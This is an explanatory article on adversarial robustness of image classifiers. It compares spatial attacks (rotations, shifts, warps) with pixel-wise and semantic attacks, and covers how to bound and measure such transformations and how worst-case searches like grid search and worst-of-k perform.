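# Spatial transformation attacks on image classifiers: rotations, translations and warps compared with pixel-wise and semantic attacks

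## What spatial, pixel-wise and semantic attacks change in an image

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". A spatial transformation attack makes the classifier err by moving what is in the picture. The attacker rotates the image, shifts it by a few pixels, warps it slightly, or rotates the pictured object in three dimensions. Most research on fooling classifiers has studied pixel-wise attacks, which leave everything in place and add a faint pattern of brighter and darker pixels. Semantic attacks, which are newer, use a generative model (a network that produces images) to edit something a person could name, such as hair colour or glasses.

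### Adversarial examples, aims and access

All of these attacks try to produce an adversarial example. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy and colleagues found that they could change a network's prediction at will by altering test images imperceptibly. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial example for an image x and a classifier C as a changed image x′ that looks similar to x but receives a different label, so that C(x′) ≠ C(x). Running the model shows whether the label has changed. Similarity is harder to check, because a precise definition would need a formal account of human perception. A workable substitute is to ask whether a person would still give x′ the original label. This is looser than imperceptibility because it allows visible changes, such as turning a photograph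 of a dog by 30 degrees, that leave the subject recognizable.

Engstrom and colleagues compare the new label with the model's earlier answer, whereas Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compare it with the correct one. The two conventions can give different results on images the model already misclassifies. If a classifier is right on 80% of images, an attacker who may pick the easiest wrong label doesn't need to change the other 20% under the second convention. An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows whether it includes those images. Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under the worst change found, avoids the problem by counting them as errors.

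A targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The choice of target affects how much the image must change. In Carlini and Wagner's results on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, the average change needed with one of their best-performing objectives was about 1.9 for the easiest target label, 3.5 for a random one and 6.0 for the hardest. All of these attacks were on the same model, and all succeeded.

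Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients (how the output reacts to a small change in each input number). A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, reserve "black-box" for an attacker with no knowledge of the classifier or its training data. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning*, add a "gray-box" class in between and say that no clear line separates the three. Because usage varies, it is safer to state exactly what the attacker could query, including whether the model returned probabilities or only a label.

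### The pixel-wise baselines

Pixel-wise attacks need a measure of how much the picture has changed, and nearly all of them use an ℓp norm. Write δ = x′ − x for the change, with one entry δᵢ per pixel value. Then

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 2, this is the square root of the summed squared changes. As p goes to infinity, it becomes ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value. Researchers also use "ℓ0" for the number of altered pixels. Pixel values below run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

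Three methods recur as points of comparison for spatial attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here θ is the model's weights, y is the correct label, and J is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attack moves each pixel value up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss.

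Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this step at a smaller size and projects the result back onto the allowed set each time. For ℓ∞, this means clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from up to 100,000 random points around an image and found that the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

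Carlini and Wagner fix a wrong label t and look for the smallest change δ to the image x that makes the model output t. They minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), where f is zero or negative exactly when the model classifies x + δ as t. A binary search finds a small constant c for which the attack still succeeds.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such faint changes work. Take a unit with n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's activation grows by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. This reasoning does not transfer directly to a rotation, because the attacker cannot set each pixel independently. Small rotations also fool networks, but this is a separate empirical finding that needs its own explanation.

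### Values, positions and attributes

Xiao and colleagues use a simple model from computer graphics, in which lighting and material determine how bright a point on an object appears, and geometry determines where in the picture that point lands. Pixel-wise attacks change brightness and hold geometry fixed, and spatial attacks do the reverse.

A pixel-wise attacker chooses δ and sets x′(p) = x(p) + δ(p) at each pixel position p. A spatial attacker chooses a displacement f and sets x′(p) = x(p + f(p)), so each pixel in the new image takes its value from another position in the old one. The full set of displacements, one vector per pixel, is called a flow field. Rotations and shifts are special cases in which an angle and two distances determine every vector. The formula does not cover turning the object in depth, which reveals surfaces missing from the original image, so the attacker needs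 a 3D model or a new photograph. A semantic attacker uses a generative model G to set x′ = G(x, a), where a is the strength of a named attribute. This can change both brightness and geometry, since putting glasses on a face adds new material and opening a mouth moves the lips.

The number of values an attacker must choose affects how many queries a black-box attack needs. For a 200 × 200 colour image, a pixel-wise attack has 120,000 values, a flow field has 80,000 (two per pixel), and a rotation with a shift has three. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that a black-box attacker who estimates the pixel gradient by slightly changing one value at a time needs 120,001 queries for a single image, while the same estimate for a rotation and shift takes four.

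Spatial, pixel-wise and semantic attacks are classes of procedure, and different procedures can produce the same image. Any warped image equals the original plus some difference image, so a pixel-wise attacker with no limit on perturbation size could also produce it. The classes differ in which changes the attacker may make and how the size of those changes is measured. Researchers also use the labels inconsistently. Li and colleagues count colour shifts and spatial warps among "semantic-preserving" perturbations, which conflicts with the narrower use of "semantic" here.

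Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that attacks on the digital file are plausible, because someone who can alter the image between camera and model has enough access that they might as well alter the prediction. The objection applies equally to flow fields and pixel noise. It is weaker for rotations, shifts and changes of pose, because a tilted camera or an off-centre object produces them without an attacker. Engstrom and colleagues give this as a main reason for studying them.

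### Reading a pixel between pixels

Moving image content can place pixels between the points of the pixel grid. Rotating a picture by 10 degrees, for example, moves a point 5 pixels across and 3 up from the centre to about (4.40, 3.82). Software therefore computes the source position in the original for each output pixel and reads a value there. Moving each original pixel to its new position instead would leave holes in the output where no pixel landed.

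Source positions are rarely whole numbers, so the program usually uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels in which nearer pixels count for more. Each pixel's weight is (1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance). Suppose the source position is (2.3, 5.6) and the four neighbours have the values below.

| Neighbour | Weight | Pixel value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
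| (2, 5) | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.056 |
| (3, 5) | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.072 |
| (2, 6) | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.210 |
| (3, 6) | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.180 |

The weights sum to 1 and the output pixel is 0.518.

If the source position moves slightly to the right, to (2.4, 5.6), the weights become 0.24, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.24, and the output rises to 0.564. The move of 0.1 pixels raises the output by 0.046, a slope of 0.46 per pixel. This slope makes the warp differentiable. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) gave the formula for it so that a network could learn to straighten its own inputs, and attackers later used the same method to distort inputs. By the chain rule, an attacker multiplies three slopes for each output pixel: the slope of the loss with respect to the pixel, of the pixel with respect to its source position, and of the source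 position with respect to the angle, shift or flow vector. The sum over all pixels gives the direction in which to change the transformation to raise the loss. If the program simply copied the nearest pixel, a small move would usually change nothing, and the slope would be zero.

Bilinear sampling is differentiable, but searching with its gradients can still be difficult. The neighbouring pixels change at whole-number positions, where the slope can jump, so Jaderberg and colleagues use sub-gradients there (a generalised slope for functions with kinks). A more serious problem is that the slope depends on only four pixels and gives no information about the image two pixels further on. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) describes bilinear sampling as the de facto standard but its gradients as poor, and proposes a replacement that uses several sample points.

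### Why pixel distance misjudges movement

Suppose an 8 × 8 image has vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternating between black (0) and white (1). Shifting it one pixel to the right, and wrapping the last column around to the left, turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. All 64 values change by 1, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1 and the ℓ2 distance is √64 = 8. These are the largest distances possible between two images of this size, yet a person sees the same stripes.

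A typical pixel-wise attack has an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, so it can change each pixel by at most about 0.031. If it changes all 64 pixels by that much, the ℓ2 distance is 8 × 8/255, or about 0.25. The ℓ2 distance of the one-pixel shift is about 32 times as large.

The distance also doesn't grow steadily with movement. A shift of two pixels brings the stripes back onto themselves, so the distance is zero. With a shift of half a pixel, bilinear interpolation averages one black and one white pixel everywhere, and the result is a flat grey square. Its ℓ2 distance from the original is 4, which makes it closer to the original than the one-pixel shift, even though the one-pixel shift still looks right. Resampling blurs fine detail in this way, so a model that fails on a warped image may be failing because of the blur.

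Shifting an image can change its pixel values most when it is striped, and changes nothing when it is evenly grey. Photographs fall in between, with most of the difference along the edges of objects. Engstrom and colleagues make the general point that images close in ℓp norm look alike, but images can also look alike without being close. Mucsányi and colleagues qualify the first claim, because noise within the budget can be visible on a clear, even surface. Carlini and Wagner had already acknowledged that no such distance matches human perception perfectly, and Mądry and colleagues left broader notions of similarity to later research.

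Robustness to every pixel change within a small ℓp budget therefore does not guarantee robustness to a one-pixel shift. The older measure persists in introductions to the subject. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, describes adversarial examples as images whose difference from the original has a small norm. Read strictly, that description would exclude the shifted stripes even if a model misclassified them. Spatial attacks need their own limits, such as bounds on degrees of rotation, pixels of displacement or the roughness of the flow field.

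### Where the attacks came from

Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard (2015) with first observing that small rotations and translations fool neural networks, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. To test invariance, Fawzi and Frossard computed the smallest transformation that changed a model's answer and used it to compare architectures and training procedures. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported a year earlier that "rotating x by a small angle" towards the gradient produces adversarial examples, but they appear to mean rotating the vector of pixel values, not the picture. In 2017 Engstrom and colleagues made plain rotations and shifts into an attack that needs only a few random tries, and in 2018 Xiao and colleagues published stAdv, which optimises a flow field. Attacks on named attributes followed. The survey by Li and colleagues dates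 AdvAttGAN, which modifies facial attributes, to 2019 and SemAdv, which modifies visual attributes more generally, to 2020. It classifies both as attacks that use generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator is trained against a second network that learns to detect generated images.

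## Choosing the allowed transformations and their limits

To test spatial robustness, the tester chooses a family of transformations to allow, such as rotations, and a limit on their size. The limit alone can change whether a network appears robust. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020), an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.6% when the images were rotated by a fixed angle of 5 degrees, but only 64.1% at 20 degrees.

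### Families and their parameters

Families differ in how many numbers it takes to specify one transformation, and this number largely decides how the tester can search.

| Family | Free parameters | What it models | Practical search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | A tilted camera | Fine grid |
| Translation | 2 | An off-centre object | Fine grid |
| Similarity (shift, rotation, uniform scaling) | 4 | The same, at another distance | Coarse grid or gradient steps |
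| Affine | 6 | Also stretching and shear | Random tries or gradient steps |
| Perspective | 8 | A flat surface seen from another angle | Random tries or gradient steps |
| Flow field | 2 per pixel | Lens distortion, refraction, arbitrary warps | Gradient steps |

An affine map sends a point p to Ap + t, where the 2 × 2 matrix A has four free entries and the shift t has two. A perspective map adds two more parameters, which let parallel lines converge. Because a road sign is flat, a perspective map describes exactly how it looks from an angle. No family in the table fully covers how a solid object's appearance changes when it turns in depth.

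With ten values per parameter, a grid over rotation and shift has 1,000 points, an affine grid has a million and a perspective grid has 100 million. At 1,000 predictions a second, searching these grids for a single image takes one second, 17 minutes and 28 hours, respectively. Engstrom and colleagues could search rotations and shifts exhaustively because such a grid is small. In *Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) rule out grid search as impractical for flow fields and follow the gradient instead.

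A tester can't tell from the parameter count which changes a family of transformations contains. Unrestricted affine maps include mirror images and can squash a picture almost flat, so the tester has to limit rotation, scaling and shear separately. Hu and colleagues point out that a tester using a broad family need not know in advance which changes will occur, but they also say that it is harder to defend a model against such a family.

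### Degrees, pixels and displacement

Degrees and pixels are the easiest limits to understand, but an angle does not say how far the image content moves. Rotating an image by an angle θ about its centre moves a point at distance r from the centre by 2r · sin(θ/2). In a 224 × 224 image the corners lie 112√2, or about 158, pixels from the centre, which gives these displacements:

| Point | Distance from centre | Moved by 1 degree | Moved by 30 degrees |
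|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway to the middle of an edge | 56 | 1.0 | 29 |
| Middle of an edge | 112 | 2.0 | 58 |
| Corner | 158 | 2.8 | 82 |

A single angle limit therefore lets pixels in the same image move very different distances, and it is hard to compare with a limit on shifts. Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which would be 22 pixels here. A 30-degree rotation moves the corners almost four times as far.

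Zhang and Wang limit displacement directly. If the flow field moves pixel i by uᵢ horizontally and vᵢ vertically, they require

maxᵢ √(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) ≤ ε.

They found that setting ε to 1% of the image size, or about 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10, gave a reasonable trade-off between visual quality and attack strength. In the 224-pixel example, 1% is 2.24 pixels, and a rotation of just over 0.8 degrees moves the corners farther than that.

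This measure restricts large, uniform movements more than small, irregular ones. Shifting a whole CIFAR-10 image by three pixels exceeds the limit tenfold, although the picture looks the same, while a flow field that pushes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions can stay within it. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that, without a smoothness penalty like the one Xiao and colleagues use, the images resemble the originals less as ε approaches one pixel.

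### Distance along the set of transformed images

Fawzi and Frossard (2015) argue in *Manitest* that adding up parameter values is of little use for measuring rotations, shifts and changes of scale together, because the parameters are of different kinds. The ℓ2 distance between the original and transformed images also fails as a common measure, because once a small object has moved clear of its old position, the distance stays the same however much further the object moves or turns.

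Their solution is to measure the route from one image to the other. As the transformation grows gradually from nothing to its final value, the image changes a little at each moment. If γ is such a route and I_γ(t) is the image at time t, the length of the route is

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ ‖ d/dt I_γ(t) ‖₂ dt.

The size of the transformation is its geodesic distance, the length of the shortest route to it. Fawzi and Frossard divide this length by the ℓ2 norm of the original image. For the 8 × 8 stripes in the previous section, each pixel of sideways shift adds 8 to the length, so a two-pixel shift has length 16 even though its ℓ2 distance from the original is zero.

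Manitest uses this distance to find the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's answer. It lays a grid over the transformation parameters and starts at the point with no transformation. At each step it takes the unvisited grid point with the smallest estimated distance from the start, applies that transformation to the image and runs the classifier. It stops if the label has changed, and otherwise updates the estimated distances of the neighbouring points. Because it visits points in order of distance, the first transformation that changes the label is the smallest on the grid that does so, up to errors in the distance estimates. A network's invariance score is the average of these smallest distances over many images, and a higher score means a more robust network.

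Fawzi and Frossard found that classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in invariance. On MNIST, a convolutional network had a 0.7% test error and an invariance score of 1.7 for shifts. A classifier built on scattering transforms (fixed filters designed to tolerate deformation) had a slightly higher error, 0.8%, but an invariance score of 2.1. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network lowered the error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but strongly raised its invariance. Even with the third layer, the smallest transformation that fooled the network was hardly perceptible for images with average scores or below.

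The cost of Manitest grows exponentially with the number of parameters. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* by Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) replaces the grid with gradient steps, in a method named ManiFool. It works as follows:

1. Compute the change in pixel values that would most quickly bring the classifier to a different answer.
2. Keep only the part of that change which a small transformation can produce.
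3. Convert this part into an actual transformation, and apply it to the image.
4. Repeat until the label changes, then combine all the steps into one transformation.

ManiFool runs the search once for each of the most probable wrong labels and keeps the result with the smallest geodesic distance.

Kanbak and colleagues compared ManiFool with Manitest on 1,000 MNIST images. In this comparison, a higher score means that the search missed a smaller fooling transformation. With four parameters, ManiFool averaged 1.26 against Manitest's 1.25 and took 3.1 seconds per image instead of 29.5. With shifts alone, it saved almost no time and scored 1.68 against 1.54, so it overstated the network's robustness to shifts by about 9%. ManiFool was fast enough to test large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Deeper networks were more invariant than shallower ones of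 the same type, but the 18-layer ResNet-18 was less invariant than the 16-layer VGG-16.

Engstrom and colleagues object that geodesic distance is harder to interpret than degrees and pixels, and that a gradient method may end far from the true worst case. The first objection seems right, because the distance depends on the picture as well as the movement, so the same shift can have different distances on two images. A score of 1.26 is useful for ranking networks, but an engineer can't use it to work out how level a camera has to be. The MNIST comparison partly answers the second objection, but it covers one small network on simple images, and there is no such check for ImageNet.

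### Wasserstein distance

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treat brightness as a mass that an attacker can move around. They scale two images x and y so that the pixel values of each sum to 1. A transport plan Π states how much mass Πᵢⱼ goes from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the cost of that move, which grows with distance. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

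d(x, y) = min over Π of Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ,

where the mass leaving each pixel i must equal xᵢ and the mass arriving at each pixel j must equal yⱼ. Moving 10% of the mass by one pixel costs 0.1. Within that limit, Wong and colleagues cut a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%.

Wong and colleagues say the Wasserstein distance naturally covers rotation, translation and scaling, but this holds only at limits much larger than 0.1. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel already gives a distance of 1, if nothing falls off the edge. Hu and colleagues measured average distances of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.7 for shifts of 5%, 10% and 20% on CIFAR-10. The distance is roughly proportional to the movement, which is an advantage over ℓ2. But to save computation, Wong and colleagues let mass move only to nearby pixels, and Hu and colleagues note that a 5 × 5 neighbourhood rules out any shift of more than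 two pixels.

Hu and colleagues also found a flaw in the definition. Scaling each image's pixel values to sum to 1 discards its overall brightness, so a dimmed image is at distance zero from the original. Dividing all pixel values by 30 made a supposedly robust model misclassify 86% of the MNIST test set. They therefore require the total brightness to stay the same. This rules out dimming, but it also rules out simply enlarging a white digit on a black background, because the enlarged digit has a higher total brightness.

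The original attack was also weak. According to Hu and colleagues, it often used less than half of its allowed distance, and *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) attributes its substantially suboptimal performance to errors in the approximate projection. A weak attack can make a model appear much more robust than it is. At the same limit, a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist Wasserstein attacks kept 82% accuracy under the original attack and 20% under Hu and colleagues' attack.

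Testing a model against Wasserstein attacks is a poor substitute for testing it against rotations or translations. With a 5-degree rotation on CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein-trained model of Hu and colleagues reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary network. It did better than the ordinary network at 20 degrees (70.6% against 64.1%), but worse at every translation they tried on that dataset.

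### Learned perceptual distance

A neural network can also be used to estimate how different two images look. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) for this. LPIPS passes both images through a trained network, normalises the internal activations at each layer, joins them into one vector per image and takes the ℓ2 distance between the vectors.

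To check the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants an original and an attacked image for one second each, separated by a short blank, and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack, including the smooth warps of Xiao and colleagues. The share of "different" answers correlated closely with LPIPS distance (r = 0.94). Participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs different, so few answers were guesses.

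This supports LPIPS for faint warps, but it is weaker evidence for rotations and shifts, which the study did not include. *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues, 2024) measured how large a rotation, shift, change of scale or change in the colour of the light must be before people notice it, and compared these thresholds with the ones implied by six image distances, four of them learned. None of the distances matched people on all the transformations. A perceptual limit also allows noise and recolouring, so it does not define a spatial attack by itself and works better as a second limit on top of a spatial one.

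### When the correct label changes

Both studies asked people whether they could see a difference, not whether they would still give the image its original label. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise distinguish imperceptible changes from "unrestricted" ones, which may be visible as long as people would still give the image the same label.

Some transformations change the correct label. Rotating an image by 180 degrees turns a 6 into a 9 and reverses an arrow. Mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side and makes the left lung look like the right one. In-plane rotation cannot mirror an image, but affine transformations can unless the limits exclude reflections. A translation can move the detail that determines the label out of the frame. A changed prediction in these cases may be correct, and counting it as an error would then understate the model's robustness.

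Published limits are seldom based on data about whether people can still recognise the transformed images. Engstrom and colleagues chose theirs to keep the images visually similar to the originals. Fawzi and Frossard did not measure recognition, but judged that people would probably still recognise even the most heavily transformed images in their tests. This is plausible for photographs of animals and vehicles.

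A small experiment with human raters can measure how often the allowed transformations change an image's correct label. Raters see one image at a time, without the original beside it, and choose from the same labels as the model. Some images should be untouched, to measure the raters' usual error rate. The transformed images should include both failures found by the attack and random draws at the limit, because an attack may pick out the images that have become ambiguous. Results should be reported by class, since an average over ten digits can hide a problem with 6 and 9. If 300 transformed images produce no changed label, the true rate is probably below about 1% (the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/300).

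Alabau-Bosque and colleagues set the visibility threshold at the point where people pick out the altered image 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty. For recognition, the midpoint between guessing and perfect accuracy would be far too lax a limit, because many of the labels would already be wrong. A better limit is the largest transformation at which raters recognize images about as well as untouched ones.

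### Limits from the conditions of use

Human recognition sets an upper bound on the transformations in a fair test of a classifier, but it doesn't determine which ones the system will meet in use. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) base their limits on operating conditions. They test a landing system in which a network finds the four corners of a runway and a geometric solver computes the aircraft's position from them. Their limits on camera roll range from 2 to 30 degrees. They assign up to 5 degrees to crosswinds and light turbulence, 10 to 15 to heavy turbulence and tight manoeuvres, and 20 to 30 to extreme conditions. They stop at 30 because airliners rarely bank further. A failure at 4 degrees therefore has quite different safety implications from a failure at 28.

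The correct answer here is a position in space, which rolling the camera does not change, so the test needs no human raters. It does need an error limit, and Theau and Ducoffe count a position more than 1,000 metres off as a breach. This limit is generous, because the standard solver's median error was about 201 metres in a check on 1,000 images.

Their choice of transformations suits the conditions of use less well. They leave out translation because a shift can make the system switch to a different detected object, which breaks the continuity their search method assumes. But a runway can easily appear off-centre during an approach, and such a switch is one of the failures a test should find.

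Other applications can set their limits the same way, from recorded data. The operator of a fixed camera could log its tilt for several months, then set one limit at the angle that covers 99% of the readings and another at the largest tilt the mounting allows. The operator could then report robust accuracy at both limits. If people cannot recognise images tilted to the second limit, failures there are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, but the operator still needs to know about them.

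## Searching for the worst rotation and translation

After setting the limits, the tester has to find the transformation within them that most degrades the model's performance. Following the gradient works well for pixel-wise attacks but badly for rotations and shifts, where trying ten random ones usually works better.

### Three searches on the same models

Put the origin at the centre of the image. Engstrom and colleagues rotate the picture by an angle θ and then shift it by δu pixels horizontally and δv pixels vertically, so the content at (u, v) moves to

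u′ = u · cos θ − v · sin θ + δu
v′ = u · sin θ + v · cos θ + δv.

Write T(x; δu, δv, θ) for the resulting image, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The attacker then looks for

max over δu, δv, θ of L(T(x; δu, δv, θ), y).

The angle may be up to 30 degrees in either direction. The shift limit of roughly 10% comes to 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels on ImageNet, where the images are 299 pixels wide. Within these limits, Engstrom and colleagues search in three ways:

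- Gradient ascent starts from a random transformation and takes 200 steps in the direction that raises the loss, each 1% of the allowed range. It needs white-box access, and every step costs a forward and a backward pass through the network.
- Grid search tries 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination, which makes 775 transformations per image. It needs only the model's outputs.
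- Worst-of-k draws k random transformations and keeps the one on which the model does worst. With k = 10 it costs ten queries, and the attacker can choose all ten before seeing any answer.

Picking the transformation with the highest loss takes the model's probabilities. To learn whether any of the ten fools the model, labels are enough.

The MNIST model was a small convolutional network and the other two were ResNets, a standard type of deep convolutional network. None had been specially trained to resist rotations. Their accuracy was as follows.

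| Test images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient ascent | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid search | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10, 200 steps of gradient ascent lowered accuracy slightly less than a single random transformation did, and on ImageNet the two lowered it by about the same amount. A tester who ran only the gradient attack would have reported 63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a model that grid search reduces to 3%.

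The grid is coarse, with shifts 12 pixels apart and angles 2 degrees apart on ImageNet, so it can miss failures between grid points. The true worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 31.42%.

Rotation did more damage than translation. On CIFAR-10, the model kept 24.71% accuracy when the grid contained only rotations and 66.17% when it contained only translations. The ImageNet figures were 44.98% and 60.42%. On MNIST, neither did much damage alone (70.98% for rotations and 89.80% for translations), but the combined grid reduced accuracy to 26.02%, so testing them separately would have greatly overstated that model's robustness.

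### Local maxima and flat regions

To find out why gradient ascent failed, Engstrom and colleagues took a few random images and plotted the loss against the angle and the sideways shift. The plots have many separate peaks, most of them low. Gradient ascent climbs the peak nearest to its starting point and stops there, even if the model still classifies the image correctly at that point. The MNIST plots have fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction to follow.

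The angles that fool a model are scattered in the same way. For 50 random ImageNet images, Engstrom and colleagues marked every angle on the rotation grid at which the classifier failed. The failures form separate stretches with correct answers between them. A model can be right at both ends of a range of angles and wrong in the middle, so testing only the largest allowed rotation can miss failures at smaller angles.

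This differs from pixel-wise attacks, where Mądry and colleagues found that searches from different starting points ended at similar losses. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the small number of parameters is part of the problem. A plausible reason is that a pixel-wise search with 120,000 adjustable values can nearly always find a direction that raises the loss, whereas a search with only three values has few ways to leave a low local maximum. Nobody has proved this for these networks.

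The gradient attack had only one starting point per image. More would help, but each is itself a random try followed by 200 forward and backward passes. With the same computation, the attacker could test at least 200 more random transformations, and ten were enough to beat gradient ascent on all three datasets.

### How many random tries are enough

Suppose that a share p of the allowed transformations fools the model on a particular image. One random try fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

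1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Share of transformations that fool the model | 10 tries | 100 tries | 775 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 79% |

Ten tries find the images that the model misclassifies over a large part of the grid and miss most of the others. Engstrom and colleagues measured the fraction of the grid that fooled the model on each image. It was small for most images but 20% or more for a considerable minority. On MNIST, that minority was about a tenth of the correctly classified images.

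Vulnerability also varies widely between images. On ImageNet, a single random transformation left 63.39% accuracy. If every image were equally vulnerable, ten random tries would leave 0.6339¹⁰, or about 1%. Measured accuracy after ten tries was 47.83%, so the classifier must fail repeatedly on the same images and rarely on nearly half of the set. Grid search lowered accuracy by another 16 points because it found errors on images that are misclassified only within a small range of rotations and translations, which the ten tries had missed.

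Robust accuracy from worst-of-10 is not comparable with robust accuracy from a grid, so a report should state k, the number of random transformations tried per image. If 2% of transformations cause an image to be misclassified, a tester needs 149 random tries for a 95% chance of finding one. This still takes little compute for a classifier and needs no access to the model's internals.

### Lost content and black borders

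Rotating an image pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves gaps at the frame's corners, which Engstrom and colleagues fill with black. The model might then fail because part of the picture is missing or because its training images had no black corners, rather than because of the rotation itself.

To test whether the accuracy drop came from content leaving the frame, Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas and trained new models on these padded images. Grid search still cut accuracy from 91.81% to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 15.38% on ImageNet, so lost content can't be the main cause. The padded ImageNet model did even worse than the unpadded one, mostly because of shifts. The shift-only grid left it with 28.03% accuracy, compared with 60.42% for the unpadded model. They don't explain this, and the comparison isn't clean because only one of the models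 was trained on padded images.

The canvas keeps the whole picture but does nothing about the black. For that, they filled the gaps on CIFAR-10 by reflecting the image at its edges. A random transformation now left 66.42% accuracy, against 60.76% with black fill, so the black areas do some harm on average. They are not needed for the worst case, however. Grid search left the ordinary model with 5.37% accuracy on mirrored images and 8.08% on black-filled ones. (The main results give 2.80% for what appears to be the same black-filled test, and the paper doesn't account for the difference. All three figures are very low.)

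Fill matters more when a model has been trained on rotated images. One model trained on random rotations and shifts with black fill kept 59.87% accuracy under the black-filled grid but only 40.55% under the mirrored one, so part of its robustness was specific to black corners. Testers should state which fill they used, and preferably choose one that was not used in training.

Neither control accounts for the blur from interpolation, but shifting the image by a whole number of pixels avoids this blur because every output pixel is an exact copy of an input pixel.

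### Shifts of a single pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested one-pixel shifts without searching for the worst one. They shrank each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, placed it at a random position on a black frame and then moved it by one pixel. The top prediction changed between 11% and 29% of the time across VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models. When they cut a random square from the photograph, as is usual in training, and moved the square by one pixel, the rate was 5% to 14%. The second test is closer to ordinary use, so the often-quoted figure of 30% overstates how fragile these networks are on typical pictures.

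Even 5% is surprising for a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors at every position and so should respond to a shifted image with a shifted pattern. Azulay and Weiss attribute the failure to subsampling, in which a layer keeps only every second response or fewer. For example, suppose a detector fires only when an ear is exactly at its centre, and the layer keeps only the even positions. The layer keeps the response to an ear at position 40, but if the image shifts by one pixel, the response moves to position 41 and is discarded.

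Subsampling would be harmless if the responses varied smoothly enough. The sampling theorem requires at least two samples per cycle of the finest detail, and when a layer takes fewer, fine detail shows up as a false coarse pattern (aliasing). The subsampling factors of successive layers multiply to 60 in InceptionResNetV2, so the result is guaranteed to stay the same for only one in 60², or 3,600, possible shifts. Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the intermediate layers of their networks. A one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time for early layers, and the rate rose with depth.

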